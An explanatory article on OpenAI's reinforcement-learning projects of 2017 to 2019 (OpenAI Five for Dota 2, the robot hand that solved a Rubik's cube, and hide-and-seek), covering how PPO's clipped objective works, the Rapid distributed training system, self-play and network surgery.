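# OpenAI's large-scale PPO projects: Dota 2, the robot hand and hide-and-seek

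## What were the three projects, and what is PPO?

Between 2017 and 2019 OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, ran three large projects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. One project produced a team of five programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Another trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm and, later, to twist the faces of a Rubik's cube. In the third, simulated characters playing hide-and-seek learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. Although the tasks have little in common, OpenAI trained all of these systems with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which five of its researchers published in July 2017, and the same in-house system, Rapid, which spread the training over many machines. OpenAI later used PPO to train language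 models from human feedback.

### The projects in order

Dota 2 is a strategy game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five players, each controlling one character (a "hero"), try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI started with a much smaller one-on-one version, which a player wins by being the first to score two kills or destroy an enemy tower (Synced, 2018).

The dated log in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) begins on 1 March 2017, when a learning agent got its first results against a scripted opponent in a simple test environment. In early June the bot beat a human tester rated above only about 15% of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), credits self-play,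 in which the bot learned from scratch by playing against itself. Visitors at the event then played more than 1,000 games looking for weaknesses in the bot. Some won by luring the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell.

There is good but indirect evidence that the 2017 solo bot ran on PPO. Neither of the 2017 posts names the algorithm, and in the second OpenAI declined to discuss the agent's internals. But in a June 2018 post introducing its five-player team, OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it trained the team with a "scaled-up" PPO and that the system was a larger version of the one behind the solo bot. Jonathan Raiman of the Dota team also told Synced that after the solo bot's success, his team began to think the same algorithm might one day manage the full game if it ran on enough computers.

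By June 2018 OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the project's final paper, uses that name for a later training run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

OpenAI presented the robot hand while that run was under way, in *Learning dexterity* (2018), a post of 30 July. The system practised only in simulation and then turned a real block to whatever orientation the researchers asked for. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) reported in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* that they used the PPO implementation from OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, "without any modifications".

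Two more papers followed in 2019. In September, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) described hide-and-seek agents that went through six successive strategies, each a response to what the other side had just learned. In October, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used the same type of hand as before, with a harder object. Ordinary puzzle-solving software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

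### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Each of these systems runs in discrete steps. At every step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. In hide-and-seek, for example, each hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise.

A *policy* is the function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, and learning changes them. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Berner and colleagues define it over the whole history of observations because a Dota player sees only part of the map at any moment, so their network carried a memory from one step to the next.

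Shifting them towards what? The usual target is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, sets how quickly a reward loses weight the longer the agent has to wait for it, and small changes in γ have a large effect. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second. With γ at 0.998, a reward lost half its weight for every 46 seconds of waiting. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened this half-life to five minutes, and noted that the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

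The return alone is a poor measure of how good an action was. A hero whose team is far ahead will collect plenty of reward whatever it does next, so a high return in that position is little evidence about the last action. PPO therefore trains a second function alongside the policy, the *value function* or *critic*, which predicts the return from the current situation. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the situation in general. It is positive if the action was better than the policy's average choice there and negative if it was worse.

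Nobody can observe an advantage directly, so the algorithm has to estimate it from recorded play. The building block is the critic's surprise at a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V(s) is the critic's prediction in situation s. Suppose the critic predicts 10, the agent then collects a reward of 1, and the critic now predicts 12. Leaving the discount aside, things went 3 better than expected. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up these surprises over the following steps, with weights that shrink at a rate set by a parameter λ:

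$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

If λ is 0, only the first surprise counts. The estimate then contains little noise, because only one step's luck affects it, but any error in the critic's predictions affects it directly. If λ is 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate depends on the rewards the agent actually collected, plus one prediction for whatever follows the end of the recording. This removes most of the critic's bias but adds noise from every recorded step. Berner and colleagues used 0.95, at which the weights fade over roughly 20 steps, or less than three seconds of play. An action's effects minutes later can therefore influence the estimate only through the critic's predictions, so training depends heavily on the critic's accuracy in a game that lasts 45 minutes.

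### Why a policy gradient needs fresh data

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, a family several decades old. They adjust the policy's parameters directly, by following the gradient

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\,\theta)\right]$$

where π is the policy, θ its parameters, and the average runs over a batch of recorded steps. In words: make each recorded action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

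The formula is correct only if the recorded actions come from the current policy, which is no longer quite true after one gradient step. The updated policy would choose actions in different proportions and reach different situations, but the advantages in the batch still compare each action with the old policy's average. A second step on the same batch pushes the same actions further on the same evidence, and the formula doesn't account for this reuse. For an action with a negative advantage, the underlying objective even grows without limit as the action's probability falls towards zero. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking several steps on the same data lacks a good justification and often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

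Researchers call a method *on-policy* if it has to learn from data that the current policy, or one very close to it, has just produced. *Off-policy* methods can also use experience from other or much older policies. A familiar example is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, picks the best, and is commonly trained on a large store of past experience. On-policy learning wastes more data, because the data stop being useful soon after they are collected. It therefore suits problems where new experience is easy to generate, as it is in a simulator. Andrychowicz and colleagues ruled out training on the physical hand because deep reinforcement learning needs millions of samples.

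### The clipped objective

PPO tries to get a few steps out of each batch before discarding it. For every recorded action it computes the ratio between the action's probability under the current parameters and its probability under the old ones that produced the data:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\,\theta)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\,\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects one of the two problems above. If the new policy would take an action 1.3 times as often as the old one, the action counts 1.3 times as much. It doesn't correct the other problem, because the batch still contains only situations that the old policy reached. The product is therefore fairly reliable when the new policy is close to the old one, but becomes less reliable as the two policies grow further apart.

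PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dealt with this by a hard constraint: maximize the product, but keep the average distance between the old and new probabilities below a fixed limit. That works, at the price of a more elaborate calculation for each update. Schulman and colleagues also pointed out that TRPO does not fit networks in which the policy and the value function share parameters, and OpenAI Five's network was of just that kind. Their alternative puts the caution into the objective itself:

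$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. The Dota 2 team set ε to 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

Take an action whose probability was 0.20 when the agent recorded it and has since risen to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so the gradient from this sample is zero. If the advantage is −2, the two terms are −2.6 and −2.4. Now the minimum is −2.6, the unclipped one, which still depends on the probability. The gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. A fall from 0.20 to 0.14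 gives the mirror image:

| Change in probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.26 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.20 to 0.26 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the probability |
| 0.20 to 0.14 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| 0.20 to 0.14 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

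The gradient is zero when an action's probability has already moved far in the direction indicated by the advantage, but not when it has moved the wrong way. Wrong moves are common because the policy uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that makes an action more likely in one situation can also make it more likely in another where it is harmful. With the clipped term alone, the gradient would also be zero in the second row of the table, and the sample that showed the harm could not help correct it. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient there, so the sample can still contribute to the correction.

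The policy can still move past the clip limit. Clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero there, which stops it from pushing the ratio further from 1 but doesn't pull the ratio back. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of each round, so no clipping applies and a single large step can carry an action well past the limit. Afterwards, the other samples in the batch keep changing the shared parameters, which also changes the clipped action's probability. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the purpose of the clip as removing the high incentive to push the policy away from the old one, which is weaker than a guarantee that it stays close. The limit is also relative to the action's old probability, so an action at 0.01 can rise to 0.012 and one at 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before the gradient stops.

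The rest of the algorithm repeats in a loop. A number of agents run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the program estimates the advantages with GAE. It then makes several passes over the batch in small random portions, updating the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with the squared error of its predictions. It then discards the data and starts again. Many implementations add a small bonus for varied choices, so that the policy does not settle on one action too early.

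Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With no restraint on the ratio, the average was −0.39. With ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. The negative average is less dramatic than it looks, because a single task, a running "half cheetah", pulled it below zero. A penalty on the distance between old and new policies, the main rival to clipping, reached 0.74 at best. Restraint clearly mattered in these tests, but clipping had only a modest advantage over the penalty.

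PPO learned fast on the 49 Atari games, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of them. But by reward at the end of training, it came first in only 19, while ACER, a method that also reuses stored experience, came first in 28. The robotics comparison used networks with two layers of 64 units and a million steps per task, a far smaller scale than Dota 2.

### How the Dota 2 team settled on PPO

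The published explanation for choosing PPO is a footnote by Berner and colleagues. Early in the project, the team considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies (which try random changes to a network's parameters and favour those that score well) and other policy-gradient methods. PPO was the first to show initial learning progress.

That shows only which method got working first. The footnote gives no scores for the alternatives and no details of how long the team tried each one or how carefully they tuned it. OpenAI also already had experience with PPO. When it released its PPO code, it described PPO as already its default reinforcement learning algorithm because of its ease of use and good performance, and Filip Wolski was an author of both the PPO and Dota 2 papers. A team with that expertise nearby would probably get PPO working sooner than an equally good alternative. Berner and colleagues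 acknowledged that they chose many details of the system, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary trials, because full comparisons at that scale cost too much.

The robot hand team hardly seems to have reconsidered whether to use PPO. The code already ran on many machines, and Andrychowicz and colleagues, who adopted it unchanged, found that PPO scaled up easily and needed little tuning.

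## How did Rapid run PPO across thousands of machines?

Standard PPO alternates between playing games and learning from them. For Dota 2, this would have left most of the hardware idle most of the time, because games are long and each step must wait for the other to finish. Rapid runs both steps at the same time on separate pools of machines.

Berner and colleagues describe four kinds of machine, all on Google Cloud. CPU machines called "rollout workers" run the games. One pool of GPUs runs the policy network to choose actions, and another pool, called the optimizers, computes the gradients. A central store called the controller, built on the in-memory database Redis, holds the latest parameters and everything else needed to stop and restart a run.

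### From the game to the optimizer

Valve provides a scripting interface for Dota 2 bots, which exposes only what the bot's own team can see. The OpenAI team used a debugger to load a small server into the running game, so that a program on another machine could send an action and get back the next observation. They packed the game and the server into a container, which let one machine run many isolated copies. Reading the game state through the scripting interface was slow, so OpenAI switched to a faster method that Valve helped add.

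Each copy of Dota 2 ran at about half real time. At this speed, a machine could run slightly more than twice as many games at once, so it produced more play per hour overall. Each observation was a list of about 16,000 values rather than an image. Rendering every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs many times over.

The rollout worker sends each observation to a GPU in the action pool, which processes about 60 observations at once. While the network processes the observation from step T, the game advances to step T+1, and only then carries out the action chosen for step T. This keeps both machines busy, but each action is based on an observation that is one step old. Since the agent also acts only on every fourth frame, its reaction time is between 167 and 267 milliseconds.

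Every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the rollout worker uploads the data it has recorded and continues the same game. Games run at half speed, so each worker uploads about once a minute. Earlier in the project, workers sent data only when a game finished, by which time some of it was hours old. Cutting a game into segments does little harm to the advantage estimates. The weights in GAE fade over roughly 20 steps, so for most actions in a 256-step segment, nearly all the data that affect the estimate are in the same segment.

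The segment is then split into 16 samples of 16 steps each, which are stored in the buffer of one optimizer GPU. The buffer holds 4,096 samples, and the GPU draws 120 of them at random for each gradient step. The length of a sample also limits how the network learns to use its memory, because training traces an error back through at most 16 steps, about two seconds of play, although the memory can carry information for much longer.

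### What waits and what does not

The optimizers wait for one another. Each GPU computes a gradient from its own 120 samples, and the pool then averages the results:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where N is the number of optimizer GPUs. Every GPU applies the same average to its own copy of the parameters, so the copies stay identical. Because each GPU contributes the same number of samples, the average equals the gradient of one enormous batch. This part of Rapid is synchronous: no GPU starts the next step before all of them have finished the current one. The system also limits each parameter's gradient to five times its typical recent size, which protects the network from an occasional wild value.

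The pools exchange data asynchronously. Rollout workers upload segments whenever they have them, and the optimizers draw on whatever is in their buffers. Every 32 gradient steps, the optimizers publish a new version of the parameters to the controller. The action GPUs check the controller frequently and load any new version they find, so the policy can change in the middle of a game.

The network changes quite often. OpenAI trained Rerun, its second Dota 2 agent, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Rerun reached version 54,000 after 42 days, which works out to one version every 67 seconds and one gradient step every 2.1 seconds. A 45-minute game takes 90 minutes at half speed, so about 80 successive versions of the network would have played part of it.

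A segment takes about 68 seconds to play, and the optimizers need about 67 seconds to produce a new version of the policy. New data were therefore usually no more than one version old when they arrived, as the team intended. At 120 samples per step, a GPU's buffer of 4,096 samples turns over in about 34 steps, close to the number needed to produce one version, if samples arrive as fast as the GPU uses them.

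That last condition depends on keeping the pools in proportion, which the team could not always do. Over the ten months of OpenAI Five, the average number of times the optimizers used each sample varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of the pools changed. In Rerun it stayed between 1.0 and 1.1.

### The size of a batch

At its peak OpenAI Five had 1,536 optimizer GPUs, so one gradient step averaged over

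$$120 \text{ samples} \times 16 \text{ timesteps} \times 1{,}536 \text{ GPUs} = 2{,}949{,}120 \text{ timesteps}$$

A single update on 2,949,120 timesteps used about 109 hours of play by one team, at 7.5 timesteps per second. Each timestep contains a decision for all five heroes, so the update covered nearly 15 million decisions. Berner and colleagues also list a slightly higher maximum of 3,145,728 timesteps, which corresponds to 128 samples per GPU instead of 120. Rerun used 512 optimizer GPUs and batches of 983,040 timesteps.

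The optimizers needed data from many games running at once. Rerun used about 31.5 million timesteps (32 × 983,040) for each version, and in that time one team produced a single segment of 256 timesteps. If the optimizers used each sample once, about 123,000 teams had to be playing at any moment, and a game of self-play can supply two of them. Rerun had 51,200 CPUs to run the games.

The optimizers, the action GPUs and the rollout CPUs each accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The remaining 10% covered everything else, including machines that repeatedly played the latest version against fixed opponents to measure its skill. The compute totals that Berner and colleagues published include only the optimizers' compute.

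The robot hand needed much less hardware, though its demands grew quickly:

| System | Period or paper | GPUs for gradients | Separate GPUs for actions | CPUs or CPU cores for simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | June 2018 to April 2019 | 480–1,536 | 500–1,440 | 80,000–172,800 |
| Rerun | 2019 | 512 | 512 | 51,200 |
| Robot hand, block | 2018 paper | 8 | none | 6,144 (384 machines × 16) |
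| Robot hand, block | 2019 paper | 32 | none | 12,800 (400 machines × 32) |
| Robot hand, Rubik's cube | 2019 paper | 64 | none | 29,440 (920 machines × 32) |

The ranges for OpenAI Five are wide partly because the team used more or fewer machines as availability changed. The two rows for the block describe the same task, but between the two papers OpenAI quadrupled the GPUs, roughly doubled the cores and moved to a larger network. Akkaya and colleagues also ran some of their block experiments at a quarter of the usual scale shown in the 2019 row.

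Batch sizes are harder to compare. In the 2018 hand project, each of the 8 GPUs processed 25,600 timesteps per gradient step, for a total of 204,800, about a fourteenth of the Dota peak. For 2019, Akkaya and colleagues list a batch of 51,200 frames per GPU, which over 64 GPUs would be about 3.3 million, slightly more than Dota's peak. But the 2018 paper used "batch" for a larger collection of data that the GPUs then processed in small portions. If the word has the same meaning in the 2019 list, each gradient step used far fewer than 3.3 million frames.

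### From a game to a physics simulator

Andrychowicz and colleagues reused the PPO code unchanged for the robot hand, but arranged their machines differently from the setup Berner and colleagues later described. Their workers downloaded the parameters, ran the policy next to the physics simulation instead of using a separate pool of GPUs to choose actions, and sent complete episodes back through several Redis servers that shared the load.

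The 2018 hand system most likely left out the action GPUs because its network was small. The policy's memory layer had 512 units, against 4,096 in the final Dota network. CPU cores could evaluate such a small policy at the 12 or so decisions per second that the hand needed. Running the policy on those cores also avoids sending data across the computer network at every step, but it requires more cores. The 2018 block task used 768 cores for each optimizer GPU and Rerun only 100, although differences in the simulators and in how often the optimizers reused data also affect that ratio.

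Sending complete episodes was a much smaller problem for the robot hand than for Dota. An episode ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 8 simulated seconds on one goal or reached 50 goals in a row, so it could last at most 400 simulated seconds. Andrychowicz and colleagues generated about two years of simulated experience per hour, which works out at nearly three times real time for each core. If each core ran one simulation, even the longest episode took less than two and a half minutes, not much more than the one to two minutes that a Dota segment needed for its round trip.

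Workers fetched new parameters only at the start of each round of episodes, so each episode used a single version of the policy, whereas Dota's policy could change during a game.

The hand paper describes the optimizer in more detail than the Dota paper does. The hand project's 8 GPUs were all in one machine, and each had its own Redis server and three threads. One thread pulled new experience into a buffer, another selected a portion and copied it to the GPU, and the third computed the gradient. While the GPU processed one portion, the other threads could prepare the next.

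A shared interface probably helped the same PPO code serve both projects. OpenAI built the Dota wrapper to behave like an environment in Gym, its standard toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program submits an action and gets back the next observation. The hand simulation was developed from Gym's robotics environments. Code written for that exchange can work with either a video game or a physics engine. The date may also matter, since the hand project described its system in the summer of 2018, early in the OpenAI Five run, and Dota workers had also sent complete episodes at one point.

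The Rubik's cube project added another loop, called automatic domain randomization (ADR). The simulator varied friction, sizes, delays and many other properties, and ADR widened or narrowed their ranges according to how well the policy performed. Akkaya and colleagues stored these ranges in Redis beside the policy's parameters, and every worker fetched both. About half the time, a worker set one property to the edge of its current range and reported how well the policy performed there. A separate process collected the reports and moved the edge. The optimizers also trained on the data from these tests, so the tests required little extra experience.

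### Training the vision model on the same framework

The hand's policy received an estimate of the object's position and orientation instead of camera images. A second network made this estimate from the views of three cameras. OpenAI trained that network by supervised learning on simulated images labeled with the object's true position and orientation. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the trained policy to collect a million simulated situations, then used only two GPUs to render them and a third to train the network.

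For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues moved vision training to Rapid, with rendering machines replacing the rollout workers. The listed setup had 16 of these machines, each with one GPU and eight CPU cores. They drew the hand and cube with lighting, colours and camera positions set by ADR, then sent the images to a group of Redis servers with separate queues for training and evaluation. A machine with eight GPUs trained for 300,000 gradient steps on batches from the training queue, each containing 256 scenes of three images. Other processes used the evaluation queue to decide whether ADR should make the images more varied.

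The vision training didn't use PPO, and no policy acted in the simulator. Both kinds of training used the same infrastructure, with many machines producing data, a central store, and a group of GPUs that learned from the data and averaged their gradients. Vision was easier in one respect, because the correct position of a cube in an image stays correct however much the network has changed since a machine rendered it. The advantage of an action depends on the policy that took it, so it doesn't stay correct as the policy changes.

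### An open system tries the same task

OpenAI never released Rapid. Mei, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute set out to build an open system of comparable scale. In *SRL* (2023), they wrote that the PPO implementation OpenAI did publish was suited to small experiments and benchmarks, and complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture or engineering details of its large-scale system. The complaint about the architecture is too harsh, since the Dota paper describes the types of machine, how data moved through the system and most of the settings. But outsiders did lack the code, which would have shown the many engineering decisions that a paper leaves out.

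The resulting system, also called SRL, divides the work much as the Dota version of Rapid did. "Actor workers" run the environments, "policy workers" choose actions for them in batches, and "trainer workers" compute gradients and send new parameters to a shared store. Most open systems of the time combined two of these jobs, commonly by running the policy on the same machine as the environment, as the hand project had done, or on the same machine as the training. According to Mei and colleagues, either choice wastes hardware when the two jobs need different amounts of it. They also found that several leading open libraries could train on only one machine, which rules out anything near the size of OpenAI Five.

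SRL handles idle time differently from Rapid. Each actor worker keeps several copies of the environment and runs one while another waits for its action. With enough copies, the CPU stays busy, and agents don't have to act on old observations the way OpenAI Five did. During training, SRL loads the next batch into GPU memory while the GPU works on the current one, much as threads did in the hand project's optimizer.

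Mei and colleagues tested SRL on hide-and-seek. They report that it reached a solution of the same quality three times as fast as Rapid when CPUs ran the policy, and five times as fast when GPUs did. Moving the policy to GPUs therefore cut SRL's training time by 40%, which is some support for the separate action pool in OpenAI's Dota system.

The reproduction of the result is a more solid finding than the speedups. It means that hide-and-seek did not depend on some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's software. Because Rapid is closed, Mei and colleagues presumably had to compare their training times with those OpenAI had published, so some of the speedup could come from newer or better-matched hardware rather than a better design. They also solved a harder version of hide-and-seek using more than 15,000 CPU cores, more than twice as many as the hand project used for the block in 2018 but less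 than a third of the number used for Rerun.

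## How did OpenAI Five learn Dota 2, and how well did it play?

Dota 2 takes place on a square map with the two teams' bases in opposite corners, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases, and both sides send a steady stream of small computer-controlled soldiers ("creeps") down them. Players kill creeps and enemy heroes to earn gold, which buys items, and experience, which strengthens their spells. Much of the strategy is deciding when to collect gold and when to fight for territory.

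Each team can see only the areas near its own units and buildings, so players have to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions for each hero in a 45-minute game. For comparison, Berner and colleagues put a typical chess game at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

### Inputs, actions and network

Most of the roughly 16,000 values in each observation described units. For each of up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings, the agent received information including position, speed, attack strength and recent health. For heroes, it also received information about their spells and items. When an enemy hero disappeared from view, the observation repeated the last known values and added the time since the last sighting. The agent received all of this information at every step, whereas a human has to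 click around the screen to collect it.

An action consisted of a main choice, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and up to three details (which unit to target, which point on a 9 × 9 grid to aim at, and how many frames to wait). With at most 30 main choices, 189 units, 81 points and 4 delays, there were 1,837,080 possible combinations. Most were invalid or differed only in details that didn't affect the chosen action. In the two games against OG, the number of usable actions averaged between 8,000 and 80,000, depending on the hero. The network had separate outputs for the main choice and each detail, so it needed only a few hundred probabilities to cover all the combinations. Hand-written rules determined item purchases, the order in which heroes learned spells, and the movements of the courier that delivers purchases.

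The network's first layers compressed the observation into a single vector and passed it to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that keeps an internal state and updates it at every step. The LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. The network computed both the action probabilities and the critic's prediction from the LSTM's state.

Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, each controlled one hero. Each copy had its own LSTM state and an extra input identifying its hero. The copies could not send one another messages, although the final version combined part of their processed observations before the LSTM. Their teamwork therefore had to come mostly from a shared view of the game and from training, in which they shared some of their rewards.

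### Learning from self-play

The agent started with random parameters. OpenAI reported that in the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they were collecting gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies. Self-play kept the difficulty matched to the agent's skill, since the opponent improved at the same rate.

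However, an agent that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat that version but lose the skills that beat earlier ones, and have to relearn them when an old strategy returns. To prevent this "strategy collapse", OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones.

Each past version *i* had a quality score q, which set the probability that the system would choose it:

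$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Every tenth version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current agent lost to a past version, that version's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

where N is the number of versions in the pool and η is 0.01. Dividing by the probability compensates for how often the system picks each opponent. With 100 versions in the pool, one that the system picks 1% of the time loses 0.01 per defeat, and one that it picks 0.1% of the time loses 0.1. On average, then, a score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats that version.

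If the agent forgets how to counter a strategy from a month ago, the old version that used it starts winning. That version's score then stops falling while the others continue to fall. Because only the differences between scores matter, the system picks that version more and more often until the agent learns to beat it again. Berner and colleagues did not report a run without past opponents, so it is unclear how much this protection contributed.

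Self-play also leaves gaps, because human opponents try things that neither copy of the agent has ever done. In March 2017, OpenAI's first agent beat scripted bots but, as OpenAI put it, "got confused against humans". It began to beat humans after the team randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training. When a test player later found a way to beat the solo bot consistently, the team increased the randomization and the player started to lose. Both episodes suggest that randomization helped, though neither was a controlled experiment.

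OpenAI Five trained with random line-ups and random changes to its heroes' starting level, gold, armour, speed and several other properties. A script normally bought a fixed list of items for each hero, but in training it randomly removed some and added others. It chose the additions from items people usually buy for that hero, which was the system's only use of human game data.

A team gains a lot by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, but an untrained team that approaches it dies. The agent would therefore learn to stay away long before it was strong enough to win. To prevent this, OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and the normal value in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it and collected the reward.

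The team also assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving, to stop all five from crowding into one lane. A later test without this feature showed that it had helped little.

An agent wins about half its games against itself however good it becomes, so measuring progress required fixed opponents. OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system based on game results, with a pool of 83 reference agents. An agent that acted at random was rated 0, a hand-written script was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. An agent rated about 8.3 points above another won 80% of their games. The team rated every agent, including those trained under earlier rules, on the final version of Dota 2, so the ratings somewhat exaggerate the improvement over time.

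### Changing the network without starting again

During the ten months of training, Valve updated the game, and the OpenAI team added new inputs and actions and enlarged the network, with a major change roughly every two weeks. A trained network fits only its original inputs and layer sizes, so such changes would usually mean training a new one from scratch. OpenAI instead used a method it called "surgery", altering the existing network so that it would initially play as well as before and then continuing to train it.

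The simplest example is adding units to an internal layer. Suppose one layer turns its input x into y, and the next turns y into z:

$$y = W_1x + B_1, \qquad z = W_2y + B_2$$

To enlarge y, the team added rows of random numbers, R and r, to the first layer's parameters and columns of zeros to the second layer's weights:

$$\hat{W}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{B}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ r \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W}_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

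The new units produce random values, but the next layer multiplies these by zero:

$$\hat{z} = W_2y + 0\,(Rx + r) + B_2 = z$$

Suppose an old unit outputs 3, its outgoing weight is 2 and the second bias is 1. Then z = 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Adding a unit that outputs 0.4, with an outgoing weight of 0, gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 0.4 + 1, which is still 7. The zero weight can change during training because its gradient depends on the 0.4. If the new unit's incoming weights and bias were also zero, its output and all its gradients would be zero, so it would never learn.

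The same method worked for new inputs, which started with weights of zero. It was harder to apply to the LSTM, which OpenAI doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, taking the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. An LSTM passes its output back to itself at the next step. According to Berner and colleagues, random weights would therefore disturb the old units and make the agent play worse, while zeros would keep the new units identical throughout training. The team used small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable drop in TrueSkill, so the enlarged network behaved almost, but not exactly, like the old one.

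An exact solution seems possible in a standard LSTM. It would set only the weights from the new units to the old units and the outputs to zero, and leave the weights into the new units random. The old units would then behave as before, and the new ones would differ from one another and could learn. Berner and colleagues do not discuss this option.

OpenAI found it safer to introduce changes to the game itself gradually, starting with a few training games and slowly raising the share to 100%, and going back if the agent's TrueSkill rating fell. One such change involved "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. When OpenAI first moved this decision from a script to the network, the network made it badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks.

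Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated part of the work in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their program traced which parameters each input affected before and after a change to determine which ones to copy. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had beaten OG, the program transferred 98.68% of the parameters in about 38 seconds. They did not report how well the altered network played.

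The tools could not easily remove anything from the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in it with constant values, as did 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment. A team member later found that with those parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, but nobody could explain why.

Another way to keep a trained agent's skill is to train a new network to imitate the old one. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* used this method, and *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats both methods as ways to reuse earlier training. With imitation, the two networks don't need matching parts, so designers can remove parts as well as add them.

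### Rerun and the cost of continual training

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch to find out what surgery had saved. The run started on 18 May 2019. Berner and colleagues give its end date as 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix, but only the July date fits the two months they say it took.

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's training compute and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it.

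TrueSkill ratings suggest a smaller difference. At version 54,000, near the end of training, Rerun was rated 258, 4 points above the version that beat OG, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of games. Rerun then trained for about 2,000 more versions with a falling learning rate, which may explain some of the discrepancy. A single rating also cannot show when one agent's style works especially well against another's.

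Berner and colleagues calculated that training from scratch for two months after each of about twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They called the comparison naive, since without surgery the team would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun used fewer resources than the original run, but its settings came from ten months of trial and error on OpenAI Five, so comparing the two runs alone is misleading. Surgery saved time during development and gave the team a strong agent on which to test new features. However, it produced a weaker final agent than training from scratch did, so starting again was clearly better once the design was final.

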